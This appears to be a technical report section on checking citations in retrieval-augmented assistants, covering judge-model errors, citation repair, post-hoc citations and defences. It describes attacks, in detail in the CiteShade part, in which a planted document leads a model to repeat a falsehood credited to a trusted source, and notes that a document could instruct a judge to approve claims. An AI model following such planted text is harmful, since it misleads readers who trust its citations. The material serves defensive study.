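A judge model may wrongly accept a passage because it covers the right topic. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested 14 model configurations on real legal citations, some of which he had altered. The models caught at least 93% of citations to a wrong case. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37 to 61% in court opinions and 52 to 83% in legal briefs. For about two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted, GPT-5 described the page as explicitly supporting the proposition, although the words were not there. Where the claim included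 a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the page in 92% of these errors. A string comparison would have caught most of these quotation errors, so the server should run exact checks before asking a judge.

The opposite mistake is rejecting sound citations. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on 624 pairs of claims and sources from one long report with deliberate errors. The judges caught about 86% of the subtlest alterations and nearly all negations, but they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that supported their claims. Leung and colleagues call these rejections false negatives because they count an accepted citation as a positive result, but under the definition used here they are false positives. The most expensive judge was not clearly better than the cheaper ones at judging support.

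People don't always agree on whether a source supports a claim either. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with human assessors on a scale of full, partial and no support. GPT-4o and the assessors gave the same verdict in 56% of cases. GPT-4o chose "no support" for 18% of citations and the assessors for 35%. This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4o was too lenient, because another person who reviewed a sample of the disagreements agreed with it more often than with the original assessors.

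The server can check whether a source exists by using its table of evidence IDs, so a model judge shouldn't have to decide this. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) found that judges without outside records rated how well referenced a text looked, not whether its references were real.

### Citation precision and recall

A validator checks each citation, and two measures summarize the results for the whole answer. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentences, and citation recall is the share of sentences supported by their citations. In the weighted version that Thakur and colleagues used, full support counts as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0.

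Suppose the assistant gives this three-sentence answer:

| Sentence | Citation | Support | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| You have 30 days to return a faulty laptop. | D1 | Full | 1 |
| The policy covers company equipment, including items on loan. | D1 | Partial | 0.5 |
| You don't need the original box. | None | None | 0 |

precision = (1 + 0.5) / 2 citations = 0.75

recall = (1 + 0.5) / 3 sentences = 0.5

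If the assistant also cited D1 for the sentence about the box, precision would fall to 0.5 and recall would stay the same. Deleting the sentence instead would raise recall to 0.75, even if the sentence was true and useful. A developer who optimises only these scores encourages short answers that stay close to the wording of the sources.

### What error rates mean in use

Suppose a system writes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported. The checker catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 15% of the sound ones.

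| | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound claims | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 215 | 785 | 1,000 |

The check reduces the share of unsupported claims from 10% to about 2.5% (20 of 785). It also rejects 215 claims, of which 135 (63%) are supported. The rates in this example are invented, but they are close to the best that some current models achieve on difficult errors. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught 82.0% of the wrong page numbers in Verma's legal briefs and wrongly rejected 14.4% of the correct citations.

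The checker's rejections become less reliable as the model makes fewer unsupported claims. If only 20 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the same checker would catch 16 of them but also reject 147 supported claims, so 90% of its rejections would be mistakes.

The problem grows if one failed sentence is enough to reject the whole answer. An answer with five sound claims would then pass only if the checker accepted all five. If the checker's errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.85⁵, or about 44%, so the checker would reject more than half of such answers.

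A stricter prompt catches more bad citations but also rejects more good ones. When Verma told GPT-5.4 to verify that the cited page itself supported the claim, the model caught 89.0% of the wrong page numbers but wrongly rejected 21.1% of the correct citations. Across the 1,000 claims, the stricter prompt would catch seven more unsupported claims and reject about 60 more sound ones. This may be worthwhile for medical advice but probably isn't for a question about returning a laptop.

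### After a failed check

**Deleting the sentence** is quick and needs no further model call, but it can change the meaning of what remains. Suppose D1 excludes refurbished laptops, and the answer includes this exception in its second sentence. If the checker wrongly rejects that sentence, the employee sees only "You have 30 days to return a faulty laptop", which misleads anyone with a refurbished one. The server should at least check the shortened answer again, although a check for support may not detect a missing exception.

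**Regenerating the answer** lets the model correct a mistake or find better wording. On PrivacyQA, CiteGuard-RAG tried this for 30.0% of questions and used the new version for 29.5%. On CUAD, it tried this for 28.0% and used the new version for 16.0%. These figures don't measure how many answers became correct, because the system could accept a refusal as the new version.

Each attempt also gives an unsupported claim another chance to get past the checker. If the checker misses 20% of such claims and each draft contains a new one, the chance that one gets through is 20% after one draft, 36% after two and 49% after three. Barua and colleagues limit regeneration to one attempt to control cost, but the limit also improves security.

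**Replacing the citation**, or citation repair, means keeping the claim and looking for a passage that supports it better. This is reasonable when the model had good evidence but quoted the wrong part. Zhang and colleagues used a model to search the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had already read. With the new quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1%.

Other repair methods use a weaker test than whether a document supports the claim. *CiteFix* (2025) replaces a citation with the retrieved documents that score as most similar to the claim. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (2025) describes a score that combines the words a claim shares with a document and the document's similarity to the user's question. The similarity to the question doesn't depend on the claim, so it adds as much to the score of a false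 claim as to that of a true one.

Repairing a citation can make a wrong answer look better supported. Suppose the assistant writes "You have 90 days" and cites D1. The check fails because D1 says 30 days, which is a useful warning that the claim may be false. A repair tool then searches for a passage that says 90 days, finds D3 and changes the citation. The answer now passes but is still wrong, and the employee no longer sees the quotation that contradicts it.

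The server can reduce this risk by allowing repair only from sources that may settle the question. For a question about a return period, it would search HR policies, find nothing that supports 90 days, and have the model rewrite the answer from D1. If a cited passage contradicts the claim, the server should skip repair. Even a successful repair doesn't show that the new source influenced the answer, because the server chose that source after the model wrote the answer.

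Refusing to answer keeps the unsupported claim from reaching the employee, but wrongful refusals make the assistant less useful, as CUAD showed. CiteGuard-RAG's fixed refusal message, that the document lacks the information, can also be false, because it appears even when the document has the information but the answer failed a check. A more accurate message would be "I couldn't verify an answer", shown with the relevant passage from D1, which the employee can read in a few seconds.

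### Claims that are hard to check

CiteGuard-RAG checks whole sentences, but a sentence can contain several claims. "You have 30 days, and the company pays for shipping" could pass because D1 supports the first half. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that some errors came from models accepting compound statements on partial evidence. Splitting sentences into separate claims helps, but it can remove context. If "Refurbished laptops are excluded, but you can return others within 30 days" becomes "You can return laptops within 30 days", the checker tests a claim that isn't in the answer.

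Models usually split text into claims well. *VetScore* (2026) found problems in 11 of 120 text segments, most of them minor. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), 409 of 410 claims matched the original answer, though 13 were hard to understand on their own. But *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) proposes that splitting helps only when each part has its own matching evidence and the verdicts on the parts are reliable.

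Some claims need more than one source. If "You have until 31 March" rests on D1 and a delivery record, a checker that reads one passage at a time may reject the claim because neither passage supports it alone. A checker given both passages can reach the right verdict, but it has to calculate the deadline. *GenProve* found that models handle direct quotation well but struggle to identify the sources of an inference. For dates, ordinary software can do the arithmetic once it has the two facts.

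Comparing the numbers in a claim with those in the passage would catch the "90 days" that CiteGuard-RAG's word count misses. Without unit conversion, though, it would wrongly reject "two weeks" when the passage has "14 days". It also wouldn't check what the numbers refer to. If D1 gave 30 days for laptops and 14 for phones, "You have 14 days to return a laptop" would pass because 14 appears in D1. Negation is difficult for similarity tests, but the judges that Leung and colleagues tested nearly always caught it.

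A checker that judges each sentence correctly can still miss a condition stated elsewhere, such as an exclusion for refurbished laptops. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) calls evidence an "undercutter" if it seems to support a claim until the reader learns of such a condition or a contrary fact. Giving the checker the surrounding text reduces the risk but makes each check slower and more expensive.

A model judge also reads text that outsiders may have written, so D3 could contain an instruction to approve any claim that cites it. Fixed verdicts don't prevent this, since a false approval may be all the attacker wants. The server should therefore show the judge only the claim and the cited passage. Then D3 can't directly influence the verdict on a citation to D1, although the claim may still contain text that the first model copied from D3. CiteShade measured how a support checker performs under attack.

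The judge can approve "90 days" even when it works correctly. If the answer cites D3, the supplier's email, the judge should report full support, and citation precision and recall are both 1. The server therefore has to use the provenance record to exclude D3 beforehand.

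## CiteShade: when the cited source did not produce the answer

Suppose the assistant answers "You have 30 days" and correctly cites D1, the current policy, but the model took the figure from its training data and added the citation afterwards because D1 matched. This does the employee no harm while the policy stays the same, but if the company changes the period to 45 days, the model may keep answering 30 and citing D1.

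*Data Citation for Large Language Models* (Silvello, 2026) lists three functions of a scholarly citation: letting readers check a claim, giving credit, and recording where information came from. A citation added after the answer is generated can still help readers check a claim, but it doesn't record where the claim came from.

### Citations attached after the fact

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

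1. The cited document is among those the system retrieved for the question.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document had a causal effect on the statement.

The first condition is close to pointer validity and the second is citation support. The third fails when a model produces an answer from memory and then looks for a document that seems to fit. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany might cite a document about Berlin's nightlife just because it contains the word "Berlin".

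The researchers tested for this with a compressed version of Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from sources. The model answered questions from the Natural Questions collection, each with five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The phrase alone supports nothing, so if the model now cited the altered passage for it, they counted this as evidence of post-rationalisation.

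The model did so in 12% of cases when the altered passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These rates cover only the 63 to 70% of reruns in which the phrase appeared in the answer again.

Wallat and colleagues say that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The 57% is how often an added phrase attracted a citation, and the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful could be quite different. The passages with the added phrase were also on the right topic, so there was some reason to cite them. The 12% for random passages is easier to interpret, because an irrelevant passage shouldn't attract any citations. The experiment does show that a matching word can be enough to get a source cited, at least by one model from 2024.

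### How a model decides what to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" twice, once with a document that gave the answer and once with an unrelated document. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to begin a citation. This technique, activation patching, shows which parts of the calculation affect the result.

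An important early signal was that the name "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the decision to cite may run in parallel with the process that produces the answer. They did not map that second process, and they tested one small model, mostly with a single document at a time. If larger models work similarly, that would help explain how a model could cite D1 for a figure from D3. D1 mentions laptops and returns, as the question does, and this overlap is the same whatever number the model writes.

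*ProvenAI* compared answers and citations on a larger scale, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer 7,405 HotpotQA questions with ten passages for each. The model answered 53.5% of the questions correctly but scored 71.6% for citing the right documents, judged by title. Correct citations are therefore a poor guide to whether the answer is correct.

There is much less evidence on influence. The researchers did not delete passages in the full run, to save computation, and they report one example in detail. Asked whether two film-makers had the same nationality, the model answered correctly and cited the two right documents. By the system's measure, removing one of those documents had a weak effect, while removing any one of seven uncited passages had a strong effect.

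But the system sets its threshold near the median score for each question, so by design it labels about half the passages influential. The average score in the example was 0.97 out of 1. If that is the average over all ten passages, even the "weak" ones scored at least 0.65. The score compares the words of the old and new answers, so it probably reflects a lot of rephrasing as well as any real dependence on the passages.

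### What citations do to readers' trust

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani et al., 2025) reports a 2024 experiment in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw no citations, one or five, depending on their group. Some groups saw citations to web pages that matched the answer, while others saw citations to random pages left over from earlier participants' questions.

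Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, although random citations increased trust less than valid ones. Five citations increased trust no more than one did.

Participants moved the mouse over a citation to see its address in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%). They gave the answers they checked lower ratings. It's likely that either they checked because they already doubted the answer or checking made them doubt it, but the experiment can't separate these explanations. When people checked a random citation, they trusted the answer about as much as one with no citation.

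Even the valid citations in this study were unfaithful by Wallat and colleagues' definition. The website searched for supporting pages only after the chatbot had written its answer, so those pages can't have influenced it. Silvello describes the finding as users over-trusting answers with citations, but the study didn't measure whether the answers were correct, so its results don't show how much trust they deserved. The results suggest that a company shouldn't rely on employees to open references, which is another reason to show the quoted text beside the answer.

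### One source's answer under another source's name

Citation laundering, such as crediting the supplier's 90 days to the official policy, exploits this trust. *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026), a September preprint, describes what Guo calls the first attack designed to cause it. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, already listed citation manipulation as a technique, but Guo knows of no earlier attack that targets the answer and its citation together in this way.

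The attacker controls a single document. The model, the prompt and the other documents are unchanged, and the correct evidence remains in the model's context. For the attack to succeed, the system must retrieve the planted text and the model must repeat its false answer, as in PoisonedRAG. Guo adds a *citation condition*, which requires the model to credit the answer to a trusted source the attacker chose. That source is relevant to the question but contains nothing that supports the false answer.

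Guo tested six small open-weight models on 100 questions each from MultiModalQA and HotpotQA. Most of the questions require combining facts from several sources. Each question came with three sources, one of which was replaced by the planted text. In the main attack, this text read like an encyclopedia entry and contained no instructions. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which Guo uses as the reference model, the attack raised the share of MultiModalQA answers containing the chosen falsehood from 1% to 68%. In 13% of cases, the model gave the falsehood and credited the trusted source. In 5%, it did both and the planted text was the most influential source by the deletion test explained below.

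The planted texts, like PoisonedRAG's, contain no instructions for a detector to find, and they get past a filter for unusual language. In a separate check, a standard search placed them among the top five results 97% of the time, but that collection had only about 500 documents.

Getting the model to repeat a falsehood was much easier than controlling which source it cited. An otherwise similar text that didn't mention the trusted source's label produced the false answer in 55% of cases, but the model credited that answer to the trusted source in only 1%. The latter rate reached 13% when the text mentioned the label and the trusted source was in the position the model preferred to cite. Without any attack, the model cited the first source in 6% of answers and the second in 25%.

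A server controls both the labels and the order of the passages, so it can replace Guo's predictable labels with random evidence IDs and shuffle the passages. Guo assumes the attacker can't reorder sources, but the main results use the order that favours the attack. Five simpler versions of the attack, tested in both orders, laundered 6 to 13% of answers in the favourable order and 0 to 6% in the other. Guo didn't test either defence, so how much they would help is unknown.

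### Differences between models

The table shows the share of all questions for which the model gave the false answer and credited it to the trusted source. It lists the main attack separately from one that gave the model explicit instructions on what to answer and cite.

| Model | MultiModalQA, no attack | Text without instructions | Text with instructions | HotpotQA, no attack | Text without instructions | Text with instructions |
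|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0% | 13% | 13% | 3% | 23% | 16% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2% | 30% | 32% | 12% | 38% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 9% | 47% | 13% | 19% | 28% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3% | 27% | 41% | 11% | 42% | 18% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1% | 64% | 84% | 7% | 49% | 80% |

Each figure comes from 100 questions, so a measured rate of 13% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 8 to 21%. The HotpotQA rates also need to be compared with their baseline, because three models "laundered" 11 to 13% of answers with no attacker present. Ordinary mistakes and accidental matches probably account for most of these, since Guo counts an answer as false if the chosen falsehood appears anywhere in it, and some of the questions have yes-or-no answers. For Qwen3-8B, the attack without instructions added only six percentage points to that baseline.

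Guo concludes that models that cite more readily are more vulnerable, so the models most useful for checkable answers are also the most exposed. Qwen2-VL-2B fits this conclusion, because it hardly ever cites in the standard format and so offers few citations to launder. The other five models show no such pattern. On MultiModalQA, Qwen3-8B cited the trusted source in 60% of answers when there was no attack, and Gemma-4-E4B in only 36%, but the attack text without instructions laundered 9% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 64% of Gemma's. Guo also describes Gemma as the most inclined of the six to follow instructions, which may matter more than how readily a model cites.

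The experiment included no frontier models, and the reference model answered only 46% of the MultiModalQA questions correctly even without an attack. A stronger model might detect and report a contradiction between two sources.

### The deletion test

To find out which source an answer depends on, the server can remove one source, run the model again and see what changes. Comparing only the wording of the two answers misses a lot, because an answer can become far less certain without changing. Guo therefore compares the probabilities the model gives to possible continuations, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

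KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Here P(x) is the probability of outcome x with all the sources present, and Q(x) is its probability with one source removed. For each outcome, the formula takes the logarithm of how many times more likely it was before the removal, then averages these logarithms, weighting each by P(x). The result is zero if the removal changed nothing, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more.

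The model writes an answer token by token, so Guo adds up the divergence over every position in the answer, leaving out the citation markers. The total is the influence of the missing source. Guo then compares the cited source with the most influential one:

gap = highest influence of any source − influence of the cited source

If the cited source is the most influential, the gap is zero. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the server flags the answer, removes the most influential source, and has the model answer again.

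Suppose the assistant has D1, D2 and D3 in its prompt, answers "90 days" and cites D1. This example uses invented probabilities and considers only the number of days to keep the arithmetic short.

| Sources in the prompt | "30" | "14" | "90" | Influence of the missing source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1, D2, D3 | 15% | 5% | 80% | – |
| D2, D3 | 3% | 7% | 90% | D1: 0.13 |
| D1, D3 | 16% | 1% | 83% | D2: 0.04 |
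| D1, D2 | 85% | 10% | 5% | D3: 1.92 |

For D3, the calculation is 0.15 ln(0.15/0.85) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10) + 0.80 ln(0.80/0.05) = 1.92. The gap is 1.92 − 0.13 = 1.79, so the server flags the answer and removes D3. The model then gives "30" a probability of 85%.

The test takes one run for the original answer and one more for each source, so ten sources take 11 runs. Guo's faster version ranks the sources by the words they share with the answer and tests the top two, plus the cited source if it isn't one of them. On the main attack it caught 38% of laundered answers, compared with 46% for the full test.

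The server also needs the model's token probabilities. The software used for ProvenAI didn't provide them, so ProvenAI compared words instead. A company that uses a model through a provider's API may not get them either.

### Results of the test

Guo set the threshold at the 95th percentile of gaps in clean output. For the reference model on MultiModalQA, this threshold was zero. The table covers the main attack, the attack with instructions, and an adaptive attack by someone who knew about the test.

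| Attack | Laundered, undefended | Laundered answers caught | False-positive rate | Laundered after removal and rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text without instructions | 13% | 46% | 15% | 7% |
| Text with instructions | 13% | 77% | 6% | 3% |
| Adaptive text | 21% | 43% | not reported | 12% |

The false-positive rates are probably higher under the definition used here. The reported rates match 7 of 46 and 3 of 47 answers with citations, but those totals appear to include the 13 laundered answers in each set. Excluding them would give rates of about 21% and 9%.

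The 46% follows from how the test defines a problem. In seven of the 13 laundered answers, the trusted source was the most influential, so the gap was zero and the test could not flag them. Guo describes such citations as honest, but they are unfaithful under Wallat and colleagues' definition because the trusted source doesn't support the false answer. An employee who reads "90 days" beside a reference to D1 is misled either way, so the 13% describes the harm to readers better than the stricter 5%.

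A source that contains no evidence for an answer can still rank as the most influential, because the test measures changes in the whole answer, and a model that discusses the trusted source will write something different when that source is removed. Guo also tried a narrower measure, which records only how far removing each source lowers the probability of the false answer. On samples of 20 successful attacks from each of five simpler versions, this measure ranked the planted text as the most influential source every time. Removing that text typically made the false answer at least 50 times less likely, while removing any other source had almost no effect.

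In the laptop example, removing D3 cuts the probability of "90" from 80% to 5%, and removing D1 raises it to 90%. A test restricted to the number would therefore distinguish the two documents more clearly. For future work, Guo suggests restricting the measure to an answer's factual content, which software would have to identify reliably.

The adaptive attacker rewrote the planted text so that the answer would also depend on the trusted source. The test caught almost the same share of laundered answers as before, but the attack laundered more answers overall. After removal and rerun, 12% of answers were still laundered, about the same share as the original attack achieved with no defence. Guo acknowledges that the attacker has the advantage.

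**Thresholds do not transfer between models.** On HotpotQA, the same procedure gave a threshold of 0.206 for the reference model, 101.8 for Qwen3-4B and 14.7 for Phi-4-mini. The last two were so high because those models often cited a source that was far from the most influential, even in clean output. At those thresholds the test caught nothing, and with a threshold of zero its false-positive rate was 28 to 45%. A company would have to recalibrate whenever it changed its model, and for some models no useful threshold may exist.

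This failure also suggests that the mismatch Wallat and colleagues found in Command R+ is common in some newer models when nobody is attacking them. Answer length could explain part of the difference, since the measure sums over every token.

### Can a support check catch laundering?

Guo calls content-based defences, including checks of whether a cited source supports the claim, "structurally insufficient". Guo argues that such a check reads only the cited source, which is genuine and trusted, and so never examines the text that caused the error.

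But the checker doesn't need to examine that text. By Guo's definition of laundering, the cited source does not support the false answer, so an accurate checker would reject every laundered citation. If the assistant writes "You have 90 days" and cites D1, the checker only has to read D1, which says 30.

The experiment supports this. Guo had a separate language model judge whether each citation supported its claim. Of the 13 laundered answers from the main attack, the judge missed only two, while the deletion test missed seven. Of the 13 from the attack with instructions, the judge missed one and the deletion test missed three.

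The checker was unusable because it produced too many false positives. It also rejected 29 of 49 answers with citations (59%) when there was no attack. The mistakes were concentrated in sentences such as "this information is from S2", which contain no claim to check. Guo points out that skipping these sentences would create a loophole, because the planted text can lead the model to write similar ones.

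Server-generated citations can avoid this problem. If the model must return each claim with an evidence ID in a separate field, it has little need to write sentences about its sources, and the server can reject any that appear. A better judge would also help, since some of those tested on legal citations wrongly rejected only about one in seven. Guo's result is a strong reason not to deploy this checker, but it doesn't establish a limit on support checking in general.

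A support check can show that D1 doesn't say 90 days, but that could equally be a careless citation. Deletion points to D3 as the source of the figure, so the server can answer again without D3, and someone can look at what else that supplier has sent. In Guo's tests, the correct answer returned in about 40% of flagged cases. Deletion can also help when the checker misreads a passage. If D1 mentioned a 90-day warranty, a weak checker might accept it as support for a 90-day return period, but deletion could still trace the figure to D3.

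A company could run the support check on every answer and the deletion test only on those that fail. If the checker is reasonably accurate, only a minority of requests would need the extra runs. But to catch the misread warranty, the company would need to run both on every answer. Guo doesn't report how often the two methods miss the same cases, so the benefit of combining them is hard to estimate.

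### What deletion misses

If the assistant answers "90 days" and cites D3, the cited source is also the most influential one, so the gap is zero and the answer passes. It would also pass a support check.

The test also misses the case from the start of this section, in which the model takes "30 days" from its training data and cites D1. Removing any one source then changes almost nothing, so every source's influence is close to zero, and so is the gap. To detect this, the server would have to set a minimum influence for the cited source as well as a limit on the gap.

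Sources that repeat one another cause a different problem. Suppose the supplier sends a second email, D4, that also says 90 days. If the server removes only D3 or only D4, the model can still get the figure from the other. The probabilities are again invented, and the answer still cites D1.

| Sources removed | "30" | "14" | "90" | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2% | 88% | – |
| D1 | 2% | 3% | 95% | 0.09 |
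| D2 | 10% | 0.5% | 89.5% | 0.01 |
| D3 | 15% | 5% | 80% | 0.03 |
| D4 | 15% | 5% | 80% | 0.03 |
| D3 and D4 together | 85% | 10% | 5% | 2.28 |

When the server removes passages one at a time, D1 has the most influence, so the gap is zero and the laundered answer passes. Removing both emails at once reveals their real effect. The server can't try every combination, because ten passages can form 1,023 groups. *ProvenAI* points to ContextCite, an earlier method that removes random groups of passages and uses the results to estimate each passage's contribution. This takes fewer runs than testing every group, but the results are only approximate.

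Provenance records could reduce the number of extra runs for a company's own collection. If the records show that D3 and D4 came from the same supplier, the server can remove everything from that supplier in one run, so it needs one extra run per supplier instead of one per passage. Like counting votes by supplier, this works less well on the open web, where one person can publish under several names.

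Repetition affects honest answers too. If a staff handbook repeats the 30 days from D1, removing either document changes the answer little, so a correct citation to D1 may show less influence than an unrelated passage that affects the wording. Grouping passages by author may not help, because a different office may have written the handbook. The server would have to group passages by what they state, which requires software that can recognise when two passages make the same claim.
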